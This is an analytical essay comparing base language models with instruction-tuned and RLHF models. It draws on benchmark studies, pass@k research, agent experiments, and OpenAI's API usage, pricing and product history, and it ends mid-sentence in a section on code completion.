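
### The first Chatbot Arena tables

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) described a website where visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. The first table ranked nine models by Elo score, using votes from 24 April to 1 May 2023. They included LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, and two assistants that other groups had fine-tuned from it, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B.

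Vicuna came first with 1,169 points, Koala second with 1,082, and OASST-Pythia-12B, an assistant built on a different base, third with 1,065. LLaMA-13B, Vicuna's base, ranked below all three, so Vicuna led it by more than 104 points. That lead implies that Vicuna would win more than 64% of direct comparisons between the two.

Vicuna was built on LLaMA-13B, so a newer or larger base model can't explain the gap between them. Vicuna's makers used only supervised fine-tuning, on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Vicuna is therefore a pure predictor in the broad sense, although it learned to predict a commercial assistant's output. Its lead is evidence that people preferred a tuned model to a base model, but not that they preferred RLHF to prediction.

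Voters could not prompt LLaMA-13B well because they did not know which models would answer, so they had no reason to phrase a question as the start of a document. The site measured which model was better for someone who just types a request, which is when a base model is weakest. The ratings also rested on about a week of votes. The test was not fully independent, because the team that ran the site had made Vicuna, which it called "our Vicuna model" in the announcement that Arena now hosts. Hiding the models' names made it harder for voters to favour Vicuna.

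The site soon became a comparison of assistants. LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) added GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, Anthropic's Claude and one open model. Two weeks later, LMSYS Org's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) added four more models, including Google's PaLM 2, and ranked GPT-4 first. All eight added models were tuned to chat or follow instructions.

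## What tuning adds to a model's abilities

People may prefer an assistant to its base model because tuning adds abilities, or because it makes the base model's existing abilities easier to use. Users' votes on answers don't show which explanation is right. The argument that a base model could compete with an assistant holds only if the second explanation is mostly right. Researchers can check this using tests with right and wrong answers, although the results depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets and how long the task is.

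### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

In the best-known comparison, published in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4's base version and the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

The prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. For most exams, OpenAI had refined this method on a separate practice exam. The base model was therefore working purely as a predictor, with a carefully prepared prompt. The table gives some individual results.

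| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Medical self-assessment (MKSAP) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

The base model did better on 15 of the 28 exams and the RLHF model on 13. Some of the gaps look large but amount to only a few questions, three on SAT Math and four on GRE Quantitative, so they are poor evidence that RLHF helped or hurt performance in particular subjects. The average score is more reliable, and it was nearly the same for both models.

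OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. The evidence for this is strong for short questions with fixed options. However, multiple choice removes most of what makes a base model awkward to use, because the format determines what kind of reply is needed and where it should end. OpenAI cautioned that it could not compare the base and tuned versions evenly on free-response questions, because how it collected those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

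OpenAI also used the base model, which it never put on general sale, for GPT-4's published scores on academic benchmarks. These included 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and 67.0% on a test of writing Python code.

The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but the RLHF version did much better. A model trained to predict web text may repeat a popular mistake because the mistake often does come next in such text. The base model did well on exams, so it probably had many of the relevant facts, and RLHF changed which answer it chose. The result fits this explanation, but OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF training data contained any of the test questions.

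RLHF also made the model less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. On part of MMLU, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

The difference between the two training methods may explain this. Next-token training penalises misplaced confidence, so a model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question scores best when it assigns its answer a 70% probability. RLHF favours whichever answer people rate higher. For example, a base model might give one answer a 60% probability and another 40%, and the reward model might score the first answer one point higher. With a drift penalty β of 0.5, ideal training would raise the first answer's probability to about 92%, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is correct.

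Most chatbot users never see these probabilities. But a company that sorts insurance claims automatically might want to send the uncertain ones to a person, and the base model's probabilities would be more useful for that.

### URIAL, a prompt in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues argued in December 2023 that tuning mostly changes a model's style. They took answers written by tuned models and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the other tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Here" and "sorry". The two models usually agreed on words that carried facts.

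The comparison makes the base model look better than it would on its own, because it had the tuned model's text to guide it at every step. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens where the base model would probably have written something else. These are most common near the start, where a single word can decide whether the model answers the question at all.

To see what a base model could do without tuning, Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL. It contains general instructions and three example exchanges in the style of ChatGPT, with answers that open in a friendly tone, use a numbered list where suitable and end with a short summary. In one example, the assistant declines to answer a question about torturing a friend and offers constructive advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, and the user never has to change it.

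They then collected 1,000 requests and had OpenAI's models rate the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the average ratings.

| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the tuned version for two of the three models. It also raised the safety rating of Llama 2 7B from 1.57 to 4.29, and a longer prompt with eight examples raised it to 4.97. In some cases tuning seemed to have made the model lose knowledge. Mistral 7B with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not.

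However, these ratings are near the top of the scale, so they may not show large differences between good models. GPT-4 scored 4.80, only 0.06 more than Llama 2 70B with URIAL. Lin and colleagues also named coding, mathematics and interactive agents as tasks that might still need tuning.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models, including the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

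| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL kept its lead on first answers only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, which were both in the original test. It lost to the tuned versions on every follow-up. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the tuned model's first-answer score rose by 1.59 points, while the prompted base model's rose by only 0.10.

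Base models prompted with URIAL did worse than tuned models on follow-up questions partly because the prompt contains none. When Zhao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B examples with two turns each, its follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, against 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding many more examples helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Adding the best three examples found by a search to URIAL's own raised the same model's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, close to the tuned version's 8.27. But the search chose examples by their effect on the MT-Bench score, so it partly fitted the prompt to the test.

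Researchers found that URIAL owed some of its success to its decoding settings, which always picked the most likely token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did worse when the settings allowed more randomness, whereas the tuned model's score hardly changed. Tuning had made good answers less dependent on settings that most customers would not know how to choose.

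Another of their experiments compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning, using the same examples for both. With between 3 and 4,000 high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost identically on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. For a single question, then, a modest amount of fine-tuning added little beyond what the same examples provided in a prompt. The premise fits that result well, but it fits the scores for GPT-4 and Llama 3 less well, unless someone can find a much better prompt than URIAL.

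### One right answer in twenty

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with newer and larger models. They tested 16 models, from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 20 answers was correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, large base models matched or beat their tuned versions when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

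| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.9% | 95.8% |

The measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers usually estimate it by generating a larger number of answers, n, and counting the correct ones, c. The chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one correct answer is:

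pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

A model can solve most problems at least once in 20 attempts and still do poorly when given only one. If its chance of success were the same on every problem, it could score 95% at pass@20 while getting only 14% of single attempts right. Real problems differ in difficulty, so a model with that score on GSM8K is probably much more accurate than 14%, but pass@20 alone isn't enough to determine how much.

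Pass@k is evidence about whether a model has an ability, but weak evidence about whether anyone would pay for it. A customer who asks once gets one answer, and if the software generates 20, somebody still has to find the right one. A programmer can run each version of a function against a set of tests, but someone who wants a contract explained has no such check. Generating 20 answers also takes 1,900% more computing than generating one, by the measure Leike proposed for alignment taxes.

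Munjal and colleagues also used different sampling methods for the two groups. The base models began each answer with a different likely first token and then always took the most likely continuation, which guarantees some variety. The tuned models drew answers at random. The team left a test with identical sampling to later work, so the difference in sampling may explain part of the base models' lead.

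Without worked examples, the gaps on GSM8K grew implausibly wide, with the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 scoring 33 and 31 points below their base versions. Kimi K2's tuned version solved 95.8% of the problems when it had examples, so a lack of arithmetic skill is unlikely to explain its lower score. Something about the prompt or the answer format must account for much of the difference. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, changing the program that graded the answers cut the lead of Qwen3-14B's base version over its tuned version from 10.8 points to 0.8.

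Small models gained more from tuning. On Math-500, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%, even with 20 attempts. But the base version scored 33 points higher on a test of medical calculations without examples. The results for large models support the premise about ability, but they are too sensitive to the set-up to show that tuning made the models worse.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

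In 2022 and 2023, developers used RLHF mainly to train models to give answers that people liked. By 2025, they were also using reinforcement learning to make models better at solving problems. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs tests on a piece of code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

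In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, by rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, this training raised the share of correct single attempts from 15.6% to 71.0%.

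Reinforcement learning may have raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0% without adding new ability. A base model that is right 15.6% of the time on average may have some chance on most of the problems, and the training may only have made its best attempts more frequent. The scores don't show whether this is what happened. For a buyer, the improvement is large either way. R1-Zero was still not a finished product, since its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added supervised training when it made its main model, R1.

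*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A model that had learned to solve new problems should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get. The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

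In one training run, the share of single attempts that solved a training problem rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model favor methods that usually worked, so it was less likely to try the unusual ones that some problems needed.

A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had sound reasoning. The pattern was similar on coding tests, which are even harder to pass by guessing, although the models compared there had already been instruction-tuned before reinforcement learning began.

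Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probabilities to the trained model's answers, similar to those of its own more typical answers. We would expect this if reinforcement learning acts as a form of conditioning, but they checked only two problems.

Distillation, in which a model learns from text that a stronger model wrote, had a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. This contradicts the strong form of the premise, since fine-tuning gave the model abilities that the base model did not show even with many attempts. It is less of a problem for pure predictors in the broad sense. Distillation is supervised fine-tuning, so the improved model is still a pure predictor in that sense, although its teacher had learned through reinforcement learning.

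The pass@k results left open whether a user could get a base model's better answers without training it or checking hundreds of attempts. Karan and Du (2025) proposed a way to do so in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method aims to choose each answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the base model's probability for the whole answer and α is greater than 1. With α at 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

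No one can calculate this for every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and tends to keep changes that make the whole answer more likely. On tests of maths, coding and science, single answers produced this way came close to those of models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them. The method takes several times as much computing per answer, but it is among the best evidence for the premise because it produces one usable answer without changing the model.

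Other researchers disputed that reinforcement learning stays within the base model's limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve, and others that reached more favourable conclusions by judging the reasoning as well as the answer.

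Their own explanation for the limit lies in how a common training method, GRPO, learns from success. The model writes a group of G answers to a problem, and each answer i gets a reward r_i of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems that are too hard for it.

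Cai and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning the model on a teacher's solutions to a few hard problems before reinforcement learning in each of three rounds. Each round used ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve in 256 attempts. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

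At least three of the five starting models had already had instruction tuning or distillation, so the 9.8 points do not cleanly measure what post-training adds to a base model. The new methods also came from a teacher. The result agrees with the distillation finding that example solutions can extend a model's range, and suggests that reinforcement learning can build on those solutions.

Both sides of the dispute agree that reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to answer correctly on a single attempt. They disagree about what the model can still get right when given hundreds of attempts, which matters for understanding what training does but rarely matters to a customer.

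### Long tasks

Agents built on language models work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and reacting to the results. The standard software for running them is designed for models that accept instructions and write tool requests in a fixed format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models often produce malformed or unstable runs in this software. *APTBench* (2025) described testing base models on real multi-turn tasks from start to finish as not feasible.

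Some of what tuning adds is a matter of format. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) introduces a way to adapt the software so that a base model can treat the record of a task as a document to continue. This makes it possible to test the base model, much as worked examples did for GPT-4's exams. The base model is still inconvenient as a product, because somebody has to adapt the software first.

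Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one task in 200. At 99% per step, it will finish about six in ten. Post-training that only makes good steps more frequent can therefore turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that usually does.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their starting models at every number of attempts tested. Yue's team had found the opposite for single answers. Results for a 4-billion-parameter model show that the agents' advantage depended on having enough turns. The percentages are the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts.

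| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid safely) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (querying databases) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

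Training mainly improved the agent's ability to recover from errors. After the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained agent made a better choice than the starting model about two-thirds of the time. From that point, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. But it was not generally better at choosing the next step. When both versions faced the same situation, its choices were better in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of grid cases.

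Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely each version was to produce entire runs. The starting model gave the trained agent's individual actions fairly high probability. For whole successful runs, including the reasoning, the two models' log-probabilities differed by about 228, which makes such a run roughly 10^99 times as likely under the trained model. The starting model would not reproduce one in any realistic number of attempts. The figure exaggerates the gap in ability, because small differences add up over a long text and the starting model might succeed by another route. The result is still a serious problem for the view that tuning only makes existing behaviour easier to reach.

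These experiments began with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, names Alibaba uses for models it has already post-trained. The experiments therefore measure what further reinforcement learning adds to an assistant. The improvement from a true base model to a working agent could be larger.

The same limitation applies to Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, who started from the tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their experiment is useful because it trained two versions of the model on the same 200 problems, one by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which works through trial and error. The hardest test questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Each version had 64 attempts at every question, with up to five rounds of searching.

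| Test questions (100 of each) | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions that needed searches in sequence, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five that the starting model had never solved, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. If the two were equally capable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a gain over the starting model. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger, because nine of these questions were solvable after reinforcement learning but not after imitation, while the reverse was true of one.

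That result counts against pure predictors in the broad sense, which can learn only by imitation. But Zhai and colleagues built the example solutions from a dataset's annotations instead of recording a skilled agent at work. Imitation might have worked better with richer examples, including ones that show how to recover from a mistake.

Developers can also put such material into an earlier stage of training. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a base model that received extra pre-training on agent behaviour. After the same fine-tuning, it consistently did better than an ordinary base model. Its performance still varied considerably with the post-training data, which the developers called crucial for bringing out the base model's abilities.

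## What customers used, and what usage can show

By March 2021, nine months after its API opened, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications using GPT-3, and its models were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) does not divide these totals by model. But the first instruct models were then only two months old and still in beta, so nearly all the applications must have started on base models.

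Companies could therefore build real businesses on a base model. Many either chose tasks where a bad output did little harm or trained the model further on their own data.

### Products built on GPT-3

Copywriting tools were among the first successes. Peter Welinder, who ran OpenAI's products, explained why in an early 2022 Weights & Biases interview, *Peter & Boris — Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3*. GPT-3's output was acceptable only about 30% of the time on some tasks and about 70% on simpler ones, but a copywriting tool could show five product descriptions and let the user pick one. If each has an independent 30% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The user can check them in a few seconds, so the product can be useful even if most of the model's descriptions are bad.

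Jasper, one of these tools, passed $15 million in annual recurring revenue within six months of launching. Its chief executive told Kaul that the company began with "vanilla GPT-3" (*Dave Rogenmoser, CEO and co-founder of Jasper, on the generative AI opportunity*). Rogenmoser thought good prompts and settings could affect perhaps 20 to 30% of output quality, and he credited his team's marketing knowledge for Jasper's early lead over competitors using the same model. Jasper later fine-tuned models on outputs its users had rated well, but he said these did not always beat the base model. "Vanilla" may only mean that Jasper had not customised the model, so some of its early output could have come from OpenAI's instruct models.

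AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the startup Latitude, seemed well suited to a base model because players want the story continued, but Latitude did not rely on prompts alone. The announcement of the game's "Dragon" model for premium users describes it as GPT-3 fine-tuned on data from the game. Nick Walton, the game's creator, posting as nickwalton00 (2020), warned people against using the game to judge GPT-3 because Latitude had blocked certain tokens and trained the model on text adventures. Latitude also used the older GPT-2 for the first continuation of a player's custom opening, to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's API.

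Other customers fine-tuned because their products needed fewer mistakes. A few had custom models within about six months of the API's launch, and OpenAI opened the feature to everyone in December 2021. According to OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021), Viable, which summarises customer feedback, raised the accuracy of its summaries from 66% to 90%. Keeper Tax, which looks for tax write-offs in people's bank transactions, added about 500 examples a week and went from 85% to 93%. Elicit, a research assistant that extracts claims from scientific abstracts, found its custom model's results 17% more accurate than those from prompting and 33% better overall. OpenAI chose these cases to promote the feature, so the post would not have included customers who gained nothing from it.

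Rachel Lim, the project's lead engineer, told AIwire (*GPT-3 Made Better*, 2021) that many people had built production-quality applications on the original GPT-3. For others, she said, the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy decided whether anyone would pay. That improvement removes two-thirds of the errors. Her distinction between a "cool demo" and a dependable product fits the capability tests, where base models could often solve a problem but needed several attempts.

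These custom models are still pure predictors in the broad sense. The customers who switched from prompting to fine-tuning in 2020 and 2021 show that prompts alone were inadequate for many products. They also show that companies would pay for a predictor trained on a few hundred examples of the right task, well before OpenAI sold a model trained with RLHF.

### What the 97% figure measures

In July 2023, OpenAI reported that the Chat Completions API, opened four months earlier, accounted for 97% of its "API GPT usage". This figure measures use of an interface, not a choice between base and tuned models. The other 3% included text-davinci-003 and the other instruct models, so the base models' share was below 3%, but the figure doesn't show how far below.

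The published figure also doesn't show how many customers switched. Before March 2023, all of this usage went through the Completions API. By July, that API accounted for 3% of the total. If its usage had stayed the same, total usage would have had to grow 33-fold in four months. If its usage had fallen by half, 17-fold growth would have been enough, and if it had fallen by nine-tenths, 3.3-fold. New products such as Snapchat's chatbot probably supplied some of that growth, but the figure doesn't show how much.

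OpenAI did not specify the unit either. Usage could mean tokens, requests or spending, and the chat model's share would differ between them because it was so cheap. Suppose that 97% of tokens went through gpt-3.5-turbo at $2 per million and 3% through davinci-sized models at $20. The chat model would bring in about 76% of the revenue. Including GPT-4, which cost more than either, would raise chat models' share, while including customers' fine-tuned models would lower it.

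Before InstructGPT became the default, it handled about half of the API's traffic, while the rest stayed with base models. Price and the choice of interface did not distort this comparison as they did in 2023, so it is better controlled. Many customers had already written prompts or built software for the base models, which would have slowed any switch.

### What the models cost

OpenAI launched gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023 at $0.002 per thousand tokens. It said this was a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models and attributed the lower price to "system-wide optimizations" that had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December.

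OpenAI's later list of withdrawn models gives a different price for the same release, $15 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. This is almost certainly a decimal error. The Decoder reported that in June 2023 OpenAI cut the model's input price by 25%, to $1.50 per million, and kept the output price at $2. The listed prices are exactly ten times these. The list also prices fine-tuned davinci at $120 per thousand tokens, which must be a mistake for $120 per million.

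For the older models, OpenAI lists the same price for each base model and the instruct model of the same size. Davinci and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 all cost $20 per million tokens, and ada and text-ada-001 both cost $0.40. These were the last prices before OpenAI retired the models. The price per token therefore can't explain why a customer chose text-davinci-003 over davinci in 2023. In early 2022, the InstructGPT models had cost between $0.80 and $60 per million tokens, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*.

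But the price per finished task may have differed, because customers also pay for the tokens in the prompt. The table gives this price for a request and answer that total 300 tokens, assuming that a base model also needs 1,000 tokens of worked examples and the trained models need none.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per request | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci with examples | $20 | 1,300 | $26.00 |
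| davinci fine-tuned by the customer | $120 | 300 | $36.00 |
| text-davinci-003 | $20 | 300 | $6.00 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | $2 | 300 | $0.60 |
| davinci-002 with examples | $2 | 1,300 | $2.60 |

Under these assumptions, a customer who moved from a well-prompted davinci to gpt-3.5-turbo cut the bill by 98%. Most of that saving came from a lower price per token that did not depend on tuning, since OpenAI later sold the base model davinci-002 at the same $2 per million tokens. At that price, a strict predictor would still have cost about four times as much per task in this example because it needed a long prompt. Context distillation, which Anthropic used to train a prompt into a model, could have removed that difference.

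At these prices, using fine-tuned davinci reduced a customer's bill only when it replaced prompt examples more than five times as long as the rest of the request. Customers who used it to replace shorter examples were paying extra for some other benefit, most likely the reliability that Lim described.

### ChatGPT's growth

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. The bank UBS made the estimate from web traffic data and called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023). About 13 million people visited it on an average day in January, more than twice as many as in December.

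Later figures come from OpenAI and count weekly users, so they are not directly comparable with the first. The company reported 700 million in 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that it had passed a billion active users by July 2026. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about one in twelve of them paying.

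These numbers clearly show demand for assistants, but they are much weaker evidence about demand for base models, because OpenAI never offered the public a free, simple website built on an untuned model. ChatGPT combined a newer model with conversational training, free access and a web page anyone could use. Most people who joined in January 2023 were choosing between ChatGPT and no language model at all.

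### Other explanations for the shift

Ease of use has the best support. Welinder recalled that prompting the first version of the API meant imagining how a suitable web page would begin. OpenAI's staff called one early user, the author and programmer Andrew Mayne, "the prompt whisperer" because he was good at it. Most customers were not machine learning specialists, and many told OpenAI that they wanted a single button for the best model. According to Welinder, OpenAI developed InstructGPT because it saw people struggling with prompts. His account comes from the seller, but it agrees with what OpenAI had already tried.

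Before tuned models replaced base models, OpenAI built software to make base models easier to use. One of its 2021 tools, the Classifications endpoint, searched a customer's labelled data for the examples closest to each new item and added them to the prompt. OpenAI claimed that this often matched the best fine-tuned systems. Another tool did the same with documents to help GPT-3 answer questions. OpenAI announced the end of both in June 2022, five months after it made the instruct models the default. This suggests that software could make base models somewhat easier to use for narrow tasks, but that OpenAI preferred tuning the model itself to building a separate tool for each task.

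Default settings probably sped up the change, since many people never alter them. But they can't be the only cause, because many customers had already chosen InstructGPT before it became the default in January 2022. Any fall in base-model use after that would reflect both deliberate choice and inertia. OpenAI's later decision to sell GPT-4 only in its tuned form had a stronger effect than any default.

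Serving several models also costs money, because a large model occupies expensive processors even when few people are using it. OpenAI at first charged some fine-tuning customers for those processors by the hour, and Welinder described the move to charging by the token as a huge engineering challenge. OpenAI cited computing capacity when it withdrew base models in 2023, but it also withdrew tuned models and kept serving two base models for years. Cost explains why OpenAI wanted fewer models better than it explains why nearly all the remaining ones were tuned.

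Misuse and reputation mattered to OpenAI from the beginning. It reviewed applications before launch, and in 2021 it also required safeguards such as rate limits or human checks and ran a content filter that it deliberately set to flag too much. Welinder gave safety as one reason for InstructGPT, since an innocent sentence could lead GPT-3 to write something very dark. He argued that a model customers can control is both safer and a better product.

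AI Dungeon showed how such problems could embarrass OpenAI. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) noted that OpenAI had used the game in its marketing. Some players were getting it to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI pressed the game's developer, Latitude, to stop them. By April 2021, the game was having trouble with OpenAI's mandatory moderation and the cost of GPT-3, according to Branwen's *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*.

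Tuning reduced the risk that a user with an innocent request would get an unpleasant surprise. But InstructGPT followed harmful instructions more readily than GPT-3 did, so protection against deliberate misuse is a poor explanation for the switch in January 2022. That explanation is more plausible for later chat models, which OpenAI trained to refuse harmful requests. When OpenAI ended its pre-launch reviews in 2023, it credited better automated monitoring and did not mention tuning. It is reasonable to guess, but not established, that OpenAI kept GPT-4's base version off the market to prevent misuse.

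Protection against copying is the most speculative explanation. A competitor with access to a strong base model could study its probabilities or use its outputs to train a rival. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" when it declined to publish GPT-4's technical details, so the motive is believable, but withholding base models gives limited protection. Vicuna's developers copied much of ChatGPT's behaviour from conversations its users had shared, which were more useful than a base model's text for anyone building an assistant. OpenAI's plan to add token probabilities to the chat interface also counts against this motive, since a company mainly worried about copying would have had reason to omit them.

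### Code completion

Programming was the most favourable market for base models. A programmer who pauses in the middle of a file has already written the start of a document and usually wants the text that comes next. The editor can send the surrounding code as the prompt, so the programmer does not have to write one, and can ignore a wrong suggestion and keep typing.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced Copilot in June 2021 as an editor tool that suggests code. It ran on a version of Codex, which OpenAI had made by training GPT models further on public code from GitHub. This extra training was ordinary next-token prediction, with no demonstrations of how to be helpful and no human ratings. In OpenAI's July 2021 paper on Codex, the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of a set of short Python problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex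 solved 70.2%. Codex was still a next-token predictor, and its improvement over GPT-3 came from changing the text it learned to predict.

GitHub reported that more than 1.2 million developers had used the Copilot preview by June 2022, when it put the product on general sale for $10 a month. In files where it was switched on, Copilot wrote nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. Microsoft counted more than a million paying users by October 2023, when Copilot's chat feature was still in beta, so most of them had presumably subscribed for code completion. Microsoft reported 20 million users in July 2025, but this and other later totals are less informative about completion because Copilot by then also offered chat and agents.

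Copilot is thus good evidence that a product based on pure prediction can succeed commercially, and it succeeded while general customers were moving to instruct models. But it was used for a task where the user checks every output, and it had Microsoft's distribution and, at first, few serious competitors.

Prediction alone doesn't determine when an autocomplete tool should show nothing. A model trained on code can always produce a likely continuation, even when the programmer's intent is unclear from the code, and its training doesn't penalize interruptions. Software around the model can help, as in an early version of Copilot, which used a small separate classifier to estimate whether the programmer would accept a suggestion and hid suggestions that scored too low.

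Cursor, a competing code editor, described in September 2025 how it had used reinforcement learning to teach its completion model, Tab, to make that decision itself. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

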